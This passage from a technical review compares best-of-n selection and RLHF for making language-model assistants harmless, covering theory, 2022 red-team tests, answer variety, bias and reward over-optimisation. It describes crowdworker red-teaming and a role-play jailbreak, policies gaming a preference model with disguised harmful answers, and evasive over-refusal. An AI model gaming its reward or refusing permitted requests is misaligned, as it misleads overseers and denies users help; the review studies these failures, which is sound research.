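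This guarantee is much weaker when β is small. If β = 0.2, a policy with a shortfall of 0.1 points must be within 0.5 nats of the ideal policy. If β = 0.001, the same shortfall allows a difference of up to 100 nats, which rules out almost no policies.

Yang and colleagues also ran simulations with randomly generated probabilities and scores. With more than 1,000 possible answers, the best-of-n policy was always within 0.01 nats of the ideal one, for every n up to 1,000. With fewer than ten answers, the gap stayed below 0.5 nats. A gap of 0.5 nats would be substantial, since moving a policy from 50–50 to 90–10 takes only 0.37 nats. Random scores may also differ from harmlessness scores, because the starting model's most common answers to a dangerous request can be the ones that score worst.

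Best-of-n selection wins comparisons almost as often as any method can at the same level of divergence. Gui and colleagues worked out the policy with the highest possible win rate at each level. This policy is also an exponential tilt, but it uses each answer's rank instead of its score. Best-of-n selection comes within one percentage point of its win rate at n = 2, and closer as n grows, because the two policies weight answers similarly. With n = 16, an answer ranked above 90% of the others gets 0.21 times the weight of the top answer under selection, and about 0.22 times under a tilt with a similar slope.

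The two methods agree less closely on low-ranked answers, which matter most for safety. Beirami and colleagues found that in their three-answer example the methods can give very different distributions even though their win rates at a given divergence are very close. With n = 8, selection returns the worst answer 0.007% of the time. A tilt with the same divergence that scores each answer by its chance of beating a random sample returns it about 1.2% of the time. Both methods win about 80% of comparisons with the starting model. If the worst answer is dangerous, users would see it more than a hundred times as often with the tilt, but the win rate would be almost the same.

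Selection still differs from tilting partly because the number of samples is fixed. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a variant that draws the number of samples from a Poisson distribution, takes the best sample, and nearly reproduces a tilted distribution. In *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) analyse another variant, soft best-of-n, which chooses among the samples at random but gives those with higher scores a higher probability.

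### When safe answers are common and when they are rare

This invented example shows how the starting model affects each method. Suppose the starting model gives a harmful answer with probability p and a safe one otherwise, and the preference model always ranks safe answers higher. Best-of-16 selection returns a harmful answer only if all 16 samples are harmful, which has probability p¹⁶. If safe answers score 5β higher, tilting multiplies the odds of a safe answer by e⁵, or about 148.

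| Harmful answers from the starting model | Harmful after best-of-16 | Divergence of best-of-16 (nats) | Harmful after tilting | Divergence of tilting (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.002% | 0.69 | 0.7% | 0.65 |
| 90% | 19% | 1.42 | 6% | 1.96 |
| 99% | 85% | 0.27 | 40% | 2.09 |

Selection removes more harm than tilting when safe answers are common, but less when they are rare. With these numbers, the two methods remove the same amount of harm when the starting model is harmful about 80% of the time.

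Tilting multiplies the odds of a safe answer by 148 in every row. Selection multiplies them by about 65,000 in the first row, 40 in the second and 17 in the third. As safe answers become rarer, this factor falls towards 16, the number of samples. To match tilting in the third row, a developer would have to draw about 91 samples instead of 16.

The divergences follow the same pattern. Selection with n = 16 moves the answers to any prompt by at most 1.84 nats, and it moves them least in the last row, where a change is most needed. Tilting has no such cap for individual prompts. It allows a large change wherever the gain in score outweighs the KL penalty, so the ideal policy changes most on the prompts where the starting model behaves worst.

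For a single prompt with two possible answers, some value of β always makes tilting match selection exactly, but the match doesn't carry over to other prompts. To match best-of-16 selection, the safe answer's lead would have to equal 11.1β in the first row, 3.7β in the second and 2.8β in the third. If the lead is the same in all three rows, no single β can make tilting match selection in every row.

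Tilting's advantage on rare answers also depends on the size of the lead. With a lead of only β, tilting multiplies the odds of a safe answer by 2.7, which would leave 97% of answers in the last row harmful. Selection would then do better in every row.

### Rank against margin

In a second invented example, the preference model scores refusals slightly higher than a better kind of answer. Asked a sensitive question, the starting model gives a harmful answer 50% of the time, a nuanced answer that explains the problem and offers safe help 40% of the time, and a stock refusal 10% of the time. The preference model scores these 0, 2 and 2.2. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a lead of 0.2 points means that people would choose the refusal over the nuanced answer only 55% of the time.

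| Method | Harmful | Nuanced | Refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Best-of-16 selection | 0.002% | 19% | 81% |
| Tilting, β = 1 | 11% | 68% | 21% |
| Tilting, β = 0.2 | 0.003% | 60% | 40% |
| Tilting, β = 0.05 | almost none | 7% | 93% |

Selection returns a refusal whenever at least one of the 16 samples is a refusal, which happens 81% of the time, because the refusal scores slightly higher than the nuanced answer. Tilting with β = 1 barely favors the refusal over the nuanced answer and refuses only 21% of the time, but it leaves far more harmful answers. Tilting with β = 0.05 magnifies the small difference in score and refuses even more often than selection does. An intermediate value, β = 0.2, almost eliminates the harmful answers while giving three times as many nuanced answers as selection.

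If the refusal scores 2.01 instead of 2.2, selection still refuses 81% of the time because the order hasn't changed, but the refusal rate under tilting with β = 0.05 falls from 93% to 23%. If the refusal's score drops to 1.99, the nuanced answer ranks first. Selection then almost never refuses, while the refusal rate under tilting falls only to 17%. Selection depends only on the order of the scores, so its results change abruptly when two answers swap places, whereas tilting changes gradually with the scores themselves.

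This could help explain why Ganguli and colleagues thought their selected answers tended to be evasive. But the example doesn't imply that selection always produces more refusals than a trained policy. With β at about 0.07, tilting also produces refusals 81% of the time, and its distribution is almost the same as that of best-of-16 selection. Training with a very weak penalty aims for a policy that refuses even more often. If the preference model ranks the nuanced answer first, selection favours that answer as strongly as it favoured the refusal.

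Whether using the margin is an advantage depends on how much the margin means. If the Bradley-Terry model is right, a small margin reflects a near-tie in people's preferences, and it makes sense for a policy to treat the two answers as nearly equal. Gui and colleagues more cautiously assume that comparisons reveal only the order of the answers, so any rescaling that keeps the order fits the preferences equally well. An average score then has no fixed meaning, so they judge policies by win rate.

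Tilting also carries a practical risk, because it would pass on to the policy any accident in the size of the score gaps, such as the inflation with larger n that Pukdee and colleagues' analysis implies. But the order of two answers with nearly equal scores may also be an accident, and selection favors the higher-scoring one as strongly as if the gap were large.

### Why a trained policy departs from the ideal

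Best-of-n selection samples exactly from its theoretical distribution, because the procedure defines that distribution, while reinforcement learning only moves towards its theoretical ideal. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) calls exponential tilting "an idealized form" of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, and Liu and colleagues describe PPO as a way to solve the underlying problem approximately.

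One reason for the gap is that training stops after a limited time. If a single parameter controls the odds of a refusal, and we ignore the penalty, raising the share of refusals from 1% to 50% takes about eight times as many small updates as raising it from 50% to 90%. A real run may therefore stop long before it reaches the ideal on prompts like the one in the first example, where tilting lowered the share of harmful answers from 99% to 40%.

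When the penalty is weak, moving closer to the ideal policy also improves the objective very little. By the derivation above, a policy that is k nats from the ideal scores β × k below the objective's maximum. With β = 0.001, a policy 10 nats away scores only 0.01 points below it, so many quite different policies are almost equally good by this measure.

Training can miss even a precisely defined target. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train three-billion-parameter models towards a more concentrated version of their own starting distribution. The training was "highly unstable", so the results include both the last saved copy of each model and an earlier one. Methods that sharpened the distribution at answering time, without training, could compete with reinforcement learning on task rewards. These experiments measured accuracy on tasks, so they don't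 show how often training misses its target when that target is based on a harmlessness score.

The penalty is also hard to measure. Gui and colleagues point out that developers have to estimate the divergence from a limited number of samples, and that an algorithm optimising against the estimate may exploit its errors. In their experiments, answer length varied widely in ways that the estimated divergence didn't reflect. Selection needs no such estimate, because the choice of n limits the divergence.

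A second departure comes from sharing weights across prompts. The tilting formula treats each prompt separately, but Beirami and colleagues note that in practice developers can only optimise an average over many prompts. In the first example, the ideal policy would refuse 99.3% of the time on a dangerous question that the starting model refused half the time, and 60% of the time on one that it refused only 1% of the time. If the second question is an unusual wording of the first, a real policy may learn to treat them alike and refuse both nearly every time, which would remove more harm on the second question than the ideal policy would. The same process can spread refusals to harmless questions, where tilting on an accurate score would have kept the helpful answers.

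This sharing matters most for prompts that never appeared in training. Tilting assumes that every answer to the new prompt has a score, but a trained policy has only what it learned from other prompts. Lambert reports that RLHF generalises across domains far better than instruction tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. This is encouraging for how a trained policy would handle new kinds of dangerous request, although the comparison is with instruction tuning rather than selection.

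On an unfamiliar request, best-of-n selection can avoid a harmful answer that a trained policy would have given, but only if the starting model produces at least one safe answer and the preference model scores it above the harmful ones. If a request for help picking a neighbour's lock is written in a language that was rare in the training data, the trained policy's refusals may not carry over, and the preference model may not penalise harmful instructions. Which failure is more likely depends on how well each network generalises, so it can't be determined from theory.

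## What tests of the two methods found: harm, evasion and variety

Few experiments have compared the two methods directly on harm. The fullest comparison is the red-team test that Ganguli and colleagues ran at Anthropic in 2022. DeepMind tried both methods on its Sparrow assistant in the same year, with a different measure of harm. These tests used models several generations older than today's, so their results may not apply to current ones.

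### The red-team test of 2022

Ganguli and colleagues recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States, who made 38,961 attempts to get harmful answers from an assistant. Each attempt was a conversation about a single topic, usually one to four turns long. The assistant ran on one of four kinds of model, each with versions of 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters. The researchers assigned crowdworkers to models at random and didn't tell them which one they were talking to.

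| System | How it worked | Attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Plain model | A language model with one example dialogue in its prompt | 5,152 |
| Prompted model | The same, with 14 examples of helpful, honest and harmless dialogue | 21,957 |
| Best-of-n selection | 16 answers from the prompted model, ranked by the preference model | 3,981 |
| RLHF | The prompted model after reinforcement learning on the preference model's score | 7,871 |

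Nearly half of all attempts were against the largest prompted model, because the researchers needed those comparisons to train the preference model.

The researchers measured the attackers' success in two ways. At the end of each conversation, the attacker rated from 0 to 4 how well they had succeeded in getting the assistant to say something bad. The researchers also ran the preference model on every answer in the conversation and kept the lowest score, so a single bad answer could set the score for the whole conversation.

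Best-of-16 selection was the hardest system to attack at every model size, according to the attackers' own ratings. These ratings had no clear trend with model size. They also did not visibly differ between the plain and prompted models, which surprised the researchers because the same prompt had reduced toxic output in earlier tests with fixed questions.

The RLHF models' harmlessness scores improved with size, while those of the other three kinds of model stayed about the same. At 52 billion parameters, the largest size, RLHF and selection had equal harmlessness scores, although selection was ahead on the other measure.

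Neither system was safe. Both still gave some answers with very low scores, and in a published example from each, the assistant went along with harmful questions for a while before it began to refuse.

A few prolific crowdworkers could have distorted these results, since about 50 people made roughly 80% of the attempts and some were much better attackers than others. But the main results still held when the researchers fitted a regression that gave each crowdworker their own baseline and accounted for the recruitment platform and how harmful the attacker's stated plan was.

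The change with size is harder to interpret because the researchers always paired a language model with a preference model of the same size. The RLHF models could have improved because the policy was larger or because its reward was more accurate. The selection systems used the same larger preference models and didn't improve, which suggests that the size of the policy mattered. But their candidates also came from larger models, and may have changed in ways that hid any benefit from better ranking.

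### How far to trust the two measures

The harmlessness score comes from the preference model that both methods optimise, so it can rise without any reduction in harm. Suppose that 16 answers are equally harmful and their scores differ only through random errors with a standard deviation of half a point. Best-of-n selection would pick an answer that scores, on average, about 0.9 points above the typical answer but is no safer. Reinforcement learning can also raise the score without reducing harm if the policy learns to produce text that the preference model overrates. The tie at the largest size therefore shows that both methods raised the score equally, but not that they reduced harm equally.

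The score is also likely to be less reliable for the RLHF models. The preference model was trained on harm data from attacks on the largest prompted model, which also supplied candidates to the largest selection system. Selected answers were therefore the kind of text the preference model had been trained to score, while RLHF had shifted its models' answers away from that kind of text.

The attackers' ratings don't depend on the preference model, but people disagreed about how successful the attacks were. Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers rate 500 conversations with the largest prompted model and 500 with the largest RLHF model. They measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.32 among the attacker and the three reviewers. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the five-point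 scale to success or failure, and to 0.55 when they also left out the attacker's ratings.

A selection system's lead in the ratings depends on the attackers' judgement alone, because no reviewer reread its conversations. A bias shared by the attackers would be a more serious problem than random disagreement, which largely averages out over the more than 1,200 attempts each selection system faced. For example, if attackers counted a short refusal as a complete failure of the attack but a long answer full of invented details as a partial success, they would have rated the more talkative system as easier to break, whether or not its answers could have helped anyone do harm. The researchers also doubted that crowdworkers had the expertise to judge some answers, such as those about weapons or chemistry.

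The way the interface presented answers probably put selection at a disadvantage. Crowdworkers saw two answers at each turn. An RLHF model's were ordinary samples, while a selection system's were the two highest-scoring of 16. If an attacker picked the more harmful answer and agreed with the preference model about which one that was, the conversation continued from the second-highest-scoring answer, whereas a deployed system would show only the highest-scoring one.

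Showing two answers makes both systems look worse than they would in use, and the effect can be larger for selection. Suppose that 90% of the starting model's answers to a prompt are harmful and that the preference model always ranks safe answers higher. The top-ranked answer is then harmful 19% of the time, but at least one of the top two is harmful 51% of the time. A trained policy that gave harmful answers 19% of the time would give at least one harmful answer in two samples 34% of the time. Selection was still the hardest to attack, according to the attackers' ratings.

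The crowdworkers also missed some weaknesses. In informal internal tests, Anthropic's researchers got harmful answers from the RLHF model by asking it to play a malevolent character, a type of attack that doesn't appear in the dataset they released. The 324 crowdworkers' success rate is therefore a poor guide to what a determined attacker could do.

### Were the selected answers evasive?

Ganguli and colleagues believed that best-of-n selection may have been hard to attack because its answers tended to be evasive. They formed this impression by reading conversations and did not count evasive answers. Neither of their measures was likely to penalise a stock refusal.

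The impression that best-of-n selection was more evasive is plausible, because it picks a refusal that scores even slightly higher than the other answers. But the RLHF policies of the time also refused too much, so the test doesn't establish which system was more evasive. To find out, researchers would have to give both systems the same dangerous and harmless prompts and have people label each answer as harmful, evasive, or safe and useful.

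Measuring how often a model gives harmful answers can't replace counting how often it refuses safe requests. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) measured both rates for 21 models on OR-Bench, a collection of prompts on sensitive subjects. The correlation between them was −0.032, so among these models the rate of harmful answers was little help in predicting the rate of safe requests refused. Refusals of safe requests ranged from 0.26% to 40.70%, and the model with the highest rate, Airavata, still complied with 11.70% of harmful requests. With only 21 models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.46 to 0.41, so a moderate relationship in either direction remains possible.

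### Sparrow: rules, training and reranking

*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes Sparrow, a 70-billion-parameter assistant that answered factual questions and could search the web for evidence. To train and test it, the researchers divided good behaviour into 23 rules, such as not making threats and not offering financial advice. In the attack test, they showed each participant one rule and asked them to get Sparrow to break it. The participant then judged whether Sparrow had broken the rule.

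Raters agreed more when the questions were narrower. In a separate experiment, raters reread 1,078 conversations and judged both whether the assistant had broken any specific rule about harm and whether it had said anything harmful in general. Glaese and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa corrects for chance, and found 0.53 for the specific rules and 0.37 for the general question. The general question resembles the one that Anthropic's crowdworkers answered, and agreement was similar too.

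The researchers trained a preference model on people's choices between answers, and a rule model to estimate the probability that an answer broke a given rule. They used both models for reinforcement learning and for best-of-8 selection, which they called reranking. The eight candidates were four answers written without a web search and four written with one.

Reinforcement learning and selection used the same two models but combined their scores differently. Selection ranked an answer by

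σ(preference score − average preference score) × (product of the n rule scores)^(1/n),

where σ is the function that turns a score gap into a Bradley-Terry probability, and a rule score is the estimated probability that the answer follows a rule. The second factor is the geometric mean of the rule scores.

With this many rules, breaking one lowers an answer's total only a little. Suppose the formula covers all 23 rules, and an answer is certain to follow 22 of them but has only a 1% chance of following the last. The geometric mean is then 0.01^(1/23), or about 0.82. An answer that follows every rule and has an average preference score gets 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The rule-breaking answer gets a higher total if its preference score is half a point above average. Selection could therefore return an answer that the rule model rated as almost certain to break a rule.

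For reinforcement learning, the researchers took the ordinary average of the rule scores, rescaled it to match the spread of the preference scores, and added it to the preference score. The Sparrow comparison therefore reflects differences in both the method and the scoring, whereas Ganguli and colleagues used the same score for both methods.

Combining reinforcement learning with best-of-8 selection gave the best results on both main measures. People preferred this system's answers to those of two prompted baselines more often than they preferred any other system's, and it broke the targeted rule in 8% of attack conversations. Selection raised the preference rate of every kind of model tested. Both reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate good answers, reduced rule-breaking compared with the prompted baseline.

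Reinforcement learning on the preference score alone made people like the answers much more but increased rule-breaking. Adding the rule score or including hostile questions among the training prompts reduced rule-breaking, and the two changes worked best together. Similarly, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had found that attackers could get harmful answers far more easily from policies trained only for helpfulness than from policies trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness.

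Both methods also depended on the same human data, so gaps in it affected both. Sparrow did no better than the baselines at avoiding stereotypes, insults, microaggressions, or medical and legal advice. To protect raters' wellbeing, the researchers had collected less data on the rules against these. They also suspected that many people who chose between answers had never done the rule-rating task and may have unknowingly picked answers that broke rules.

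Glaese and colleagues plotted the preference rate against rule-breaking, which avoided rewarding an assistant that refused everything. But they measured preference on ordinary factual questions. An assistant that answered those usefully and evaded any topic that looked risky could have done well on both measures, so the Sparrow test doesn't settle the question about evasion either.

The clearest figures on combining training with selection are for web evidence, not harm. Raters judged whether an answer was plausible and whether its evidence supported it. The first two columns of figures come from the paper. The last is their product, which estimates how often the assistant gave good evidence when the question called for it.

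| Model | Answers with evidence that raters judged good | Evidence given when needed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | 70% | 70% | 49% |
| Prompted, best of 8 | 71% | 88% | 62% |
| Supervised | 57% | 84% | 48% |
| Supervised, best of 8 | 76% | 91% | 69% |
| Reinforcement learning, best of 2 | 68% | 87% | 59% |
| Reinforcement learning, best of 8 | 78% | 84% | 66% |

Selection helped every kind of model, but it helped the reinforcement learning model least by this estimate. That model's baseline already included a choice between two answers, one with a search and one without, which may explain much of the difference. The gap between the last row and the supervised model with selection is small compared with the sampling error.

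### Unfamiliar prompts

No experiment seems to have tested how well the two methods handle dangerous requests made in ways that nobody anticipated. However, in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) tested both methods on unfamiliar prompts for ordinary tasks.

They compared a supervised model with seven billion parameters, best-of-16 selection from that model, and an RLHF policy that started from it. GPT-4 judged each answer against a reference answer. In the first task, the models, which had trained on summarising Reddit posts, summarised both Reddit posts and news articles. In the second, the models followed instructions like those in training and instructions from two less familiar sets.

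| Task | Order on familiar prompts | Order on unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising | Selection, RLHF, supervised | Selection, RLHF, supervised |
| Following instructions | RLHF, selection, supervised | RLHF, selection, supervised |

Which method did better depended on the task, and the better method on each task stayed ahead on unfamiliar prompts. Kirk and colleagues did not investigate why the results differed between tasks. The training procedures weren't identical across tasks, because the instruction-following models came from another research project.

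Summaries chosen by best-of-n selection lost as much quality between Reddit posts and news articles as the supervised model's summaries did. The preference model's accuracy was 75.8% on Reddit posts and 71.6% on news. The researchers argue that this is hardly a real drop, because people also agree less about news summaries. If so, the preference model chose about as well on news as on Reddit, and the selected summaries were worse only because the candidates were worse.

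RLHF kept much more of its performance than best-of-n selection and the supervised model did on the hardest test, which used instructions with several steps that built on one another. On the easier unfamiliar set, the win rates of RLHF and selection against the supervised model each rose by about 3.5 percentage points.

Kirk and colleagues suggest that selection may generalise better wherever the preference model does. They give toxicity as an example, since toxic text is probably easier to spot than to avoid writing altogether. This is a reasonable guess for crude abuse, but it is less convincing for innocent-looking requests where only a specialist would see the harm in the answer, because the preference model may not detect it either. The 2023 results can't be used to distinguish these cases.

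### Variety in the answers

Training can also make a model's answers more alike. To measure this, Kirk and colleagues drew 16 summaries of each of 500 posts from the supervised and RLHF models and compared their wording, meaning and logical content. The RLHF model's summaries of the same post were much more alike in wording and meaning than the supervised model's. The researchers found no meaningful difference in logical content, which they measured by how often summaries contradicted or implied one another.

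They then compared summaries of different posts. The RLHF model's summaries were again more alike, though the difference was smaller. The selected summaries were at least as varied in wording and meaning as the supervised model's. Both selection and RLHF used the preference model, so something about RLHF training must have contributed to making its summaries of different posts more alike.

Kirk and colleagues measured the variety of answers to the same post only for the supervised and RLHF models. Measuring it for best-of-16 selection would take 256 samples per post, or 128,000 in total, but theory allows a rough estimate. If the starting model had a very large number of equally likely answers, best-of-16 selection, with a divergence of 1.84 nats, would leave as much variety as choosing evenly among about a sixth of them (e^1.84 is about 6.3). A trained policy 10 nats from the same starting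 model would leave as much variety as choosing evenly among one in 22,000. Real answers aren't equally likely, but the example shows that training can reduce variety much more than best-of-16 selection does.

A stronger KL penalty did not restore the lost variety. Under exponential tilting, a policy with a very large penalty stays close to its starting model, so its outputs should be nearly as varied as that model's. When Kirk and colleagues raised the penalty, the summaries got worse, as expected, but summaries of the same post also became less varied. This is direct evidence that a trained policy can depart from this theoretical ideal, though the cause is unclear.

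Reduced variety in an assistant's answers gives better protection against people who repeat a request, but not against people who try many different requests. Suppose two assistants each give harmful answers to 1% of dangerous requests, the first at random and the second always on the same 1% of prompts. A user who sends one request 50 times has about a 39% chance of getting a harmful answer from the first assistant but only a 1% chance from the second. If the user sends 50 unrelated requests instead, the chance is about 39% for both.

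Selection also fails mostly on prompts that the starting model rarely answers safely. An average harm rate does not show this pattern under either method, so a test should include repeated attempts at the same prompt.

### Which stage of training removes variety

More recent evidence suggests that reinforcement learning often isn't the main cause of lost variety. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured variety at each stage of training in the Olmo 3 family, whose developers released the intermediate models as well as the final ones. They sampled 16 answers per prompt from seven-billion-parameter models on 15 tasks. The table gives the change in variety of meaning at each stage, as a percentage of the original model's variety.

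| Models | Supervised fine-tuning | Direct preference optimisation | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, which reason before answering | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct, which answer directly | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero, trained only by reinforcement learning | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The Think models lost most of their variety when they learned to imitate reasoning written by just two other models. Training for the Instruct models started from this less varied model but used examples from more sources, and variety partly recovered. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the breadth of the training data strongly influences how much variety each stage removes.

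This doesn't overturn the 2023 result. Olmo's reinforcement learning used rewards that a program can check, such as whether a sum is right, and had no KL penalty. A preference model also rewards style and tone, so it may favour a single way of answering more strongly. The Think models also already had little variety when reinforcement learning began. Kirk and colleagues compared RLHF with the supervised model it started from, which isolates the effect of that step. *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* also found that the supervised and reward-based steps affect variety differently, and that the effect depends on whether one measures the model's next-token predictions or its whole answers.

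Losing variety is good when the lost answers were wrong or harmful. On a set of short programming tasks, Karouzos and colleagues found that only 38% of the loss in variety remained when they compared correct answers alone. The rest came from the model making fewer mistakes. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the loss remained, so most of it was a loss of variety among correct answers. Similarly, if a policy stops giving lock-picking instructions and its refusals are as varied as before, its answers as a whole become less varied, but only because the harmful ones are gone. It would be a real loss if every safe answer turned into the same stock refusal. A test that reports variety should therefore measure it separately among the safe answers.

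The narrowing also leaves best-of-n selection with less to choose from. Averaged over the tasks, the original Olmo model's 16 answers to a prompt contained the equivalent of about 3.4 distinct meanings, compared with about 1.8 for the final Think and Instruct models. On easy arithmetic problems, the final models' figure was about 1.3. If the same is true of dangerous questions, 16 samples from a heavily trained model may be little more than one answer in several wordings.

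Developers may be able to avoid some of the loss of variety. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) added a reward for curiosity, which encourages the policy to vary its word choices. The answers were more varied in wording and meaning than those from ordinary RLHF, and about as good.

### Variety and measured bias

A policy can look more biased when it becomes more predictable. Suppose the starting model refers to a nurse as "she" 70% of the time and "he" 30% of the time. If training sharpens the distribution by squaring each probability and rescaling, "she" rises to 84%, even though the reward is the same for both words. Best-of-n selection would leave the split at 70–30 if the preference model's scores did not depend on the pronoun.

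This effect shows up only in an average over many answers, so attack tests for single bad answers will miss it. Glaese and colleagues tested for it separately by measuring how often models gave answers that fit a stereotype rather than went against it. On their scale, 0 means an even balance and 1 means the model always follows the stereotype. After reinforcement learning, the bias score rose from 0.06 to 0.10 on Winogender, a test of how models link pronouns to occupations. On ambiguous questions in another test, BBQ, it rose from 0.05 to 0.10 on average, with increases in 10 of 11 categories.

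Much of the increase in bias on BBQ seems to come from the trained model answering "I don't know" less often, rather than from sharpening. "I don't know" is the right answer to BBQ's ambiguous questions, and when the model gave a different answer, it tended to follow the stereotype. Less evasion therefore made the model more biased, which is the reverse of the usual worry about harmlessness training. The researchers compared the trained model with the prompted one, so the result doesn't show what best-of-n selection would have done.

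Bai and colleagues at Anthropic measured how positively their models wrote about racial and religious groups. RLHF made the text more positive towards all the groups, but the models remained biased, writing more positively about some than others.

### Comparisons since 2025

A limited search found no 2025 or 2026 study that repeated the 2022 red-team comparison. Newer studies have tested trained policies with and without other safeguards, but none found in the search compared best-of-n selection with reinforcement learning on harm using the same starting model and preference model.

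*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) comes closest, though it applied selection to two policies that reinforcement learning had already trained. One used Safe RLHF, the method with separate scores for help and harm, and the other used the paper's own variant, CS-RLHF. For each of 80 prompts, the researchers sampled several answers from each policy and picked the one with the highest value of

r − λ × max(0, c − d),

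where r is the helpfulness score, c is the cost, and d is the level of cost that the developer accepts. Once the cost falls below d, the penalty is zero, so unlike the subtraction in Safe RLHF, this formula doesn't keep rewarding a lower cost.

A human expert then judged the selected answers. Of the 80 from the Safe RLHF policy, 76 were helpful but only 49 were safe, and 44 were both. Of the 80 from the CS-RLHF policy, 73 were helpful and 76 were safe. The same selection formula therefore gave very different results depending on which policy supplied the candidates. The test was small, with one expert and 80 prompts, and it did not compare these results with selection from an untrained model.

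*Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) trained separate models for helpfulness and harmlessness and combined them at answering time. The combined model refused fewer harmless questions than baselines trained by RLHF, including Safe RLHF. The researchers suspect that the baselines were over-optimised for harmlessness. Best-of-n selection wasn't one of the baselines, so the paper doesn't add to what Ganguli and colleagues reported in 2022 about whether selected answers are more evasive than trained ones.

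## How far to optimise before the preference model misleads

A preference model's score can keep rising after the answers have stopped improving, and even while they get worse. Researchers call this over-optimisation, and it is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Reinforcement learning and best-of-n selection can both over-optimise, because both favour high-scoring answers and some answers score highly by mistake.

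Suppose half of the starting model's answers to the lock-picking question are safe, and one in 1,000 disguises working instructions as a locksmith's training exercise. The rest are openly harmful. The preference model correctly ranks safe answers above openly harmful ones but gives disguised answers the highest score. It misranks only about one random pair in 1,000, so an ordinary accuracy test would probably miss the problem. Best-of-n selection returns a harmful answer if any of the n samples is disguised or if all of them are openly harmful. The probability of this is 1 − 0.999ⁿ + 0.499ⁿ.

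| Samples (n) | Harmful answers returned |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 6.6% |
| 9 | 1.1% |
| 16 | 1.6% |
| 64 | 6.2% |
| 1,000 | 63% |

Selection works best here with nine samples. Beyond that, increasing n mainly makes the disguised answer more likely to appear, while the average score keeps rising.

Exponential tilting, the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, goes wrong in a similar way. If the openly harmful, safe and disguised answers score 0, 2 and 2.5, the disguised answer makes up 0.3% of the tilted policy's answers at β = 1, 2.4% at β = 0.2 and 98% at β = 0.05. A real training run might never sample the disguised answer, but if it did, the answer's high score would make it more common.

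### Checking the score with a second preference model

In their split test, Bai and colleagues used a second preference model to check the one used to train the policy. A growing gap between the two models' scores suggests that the policy is exploiting mistakes specific to the first model.

The researchers did this with policies of seven sizes. In one series, they trained every policy against a 52-billion-parameter preference model, and in the other, they trained each policy against a preference model of its own size. The two scores eventually separated in every case. Policies trained against small preference models ended up scoring poorly on the largest one. The researchers concluded that larger preference models are harder to exploit, but that even they become less reliable as the policy's score rises.

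To make the two models' scores comparable, the researchers subtracted each model's average score on a fixed set of held-out samples. They also limited answers in these tests to 32 tokens, about two dozen words, so the results may not carry over to long answers.

The split test misses any mistake that both models share. But each model learns from only half the data, so a model trained on all of it would probably be harder to exploit than the test suggests.

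The same check works for best-of-n selection. A developer can select responses with one preference model, score them with the other, and see whether the second score stops rising as n grows.

### Why the score follows the square root of the divergence

In Bai and colleagues' runs, the score rose linearly with the square root of the KL divergence because, for small changes to the policy, the score grows in proportion to the size of the change and the divergence grows with its square. This assumes that the starting model isn't already at a peak of the score, where a small change in any direction would barely affect it. The assumption is reasonable because nobody had optimised the starting model for this score.

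Bai and colleagues also found that policies of different sizes trained against the same preference model followed roughly parallel lines. They suggested that a developer could use a small policy's training run to predict how a larger one would improve. They also guessed that these lines might be upper limits on the score at each level of divergence.

Later theory gives a limit of this shape. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (September 2026) considers rewards that follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For a policy K nats from the starting model and any positive number t, the average gain is at most

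K/t + tσ²/2.

This is smallest when t = √(2K)/σ, which gives a limit of σ√(2K). Best-of-16 selection comes close to this limit. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution averages 1.77σ above the mean, and the limit at 1.84 nats is 1.92σ.

The same argument applies to any normally distributed score, even one that is badly wrong about harm. Researchers need to compare a gain against another standard to find out how much of it is real.

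### A large model in place of human judges

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used scores from a gold reward model as the ground truth instead of human judgements, because measuring the whole curve takes a great many judgements. The gold model had six billion parameters and came from OpenAI's InstructGPT project, which trained language models to follow instructions.

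The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The researchers held back a tenth of these pairs for testing and used the rest to train smaller preference models, or proxies, with three million to three billion parameters. They optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either PPO or best-of-n selection, and tracked the gold score. They measured gains relative to the starting model's average, in standard deviations of the gold score.

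Under both reinforcement learning and best-of-n selection, the gold score rose with the proxy score at first, then peaked and fell. For a single prompt, the gold score can change erratically, as it did for a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. From ten samples, a 12-million-parameter proxy picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. From 1,000, it picked an answer about a tornado, with a gold score of −0.34, and from 30,000 it picked a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55.

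The gold model therefore scored the pothole above the correct answer, the sponge, so a higher gold score doesn't always mean a better answer by human standards. Gao and colleagues name this as their main limitation. Their set-up measures the mismatch between the proxy and the gold model, but not between the labels and what people really want.

They suggest two main causes of over-optimisation. The first is noise. If a proxy's score is the gold score plus an independent error, choosing high scores also selects for lucky errors. When both parts follow normal distributions, the share of the gain that is real is

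Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(error)).

If the error's standard deviation is half that of the gold score, this share is 1/(1 + 0.25), or 80%. Such noise makes gains smaller than they look, but the gold score would still keep rising.

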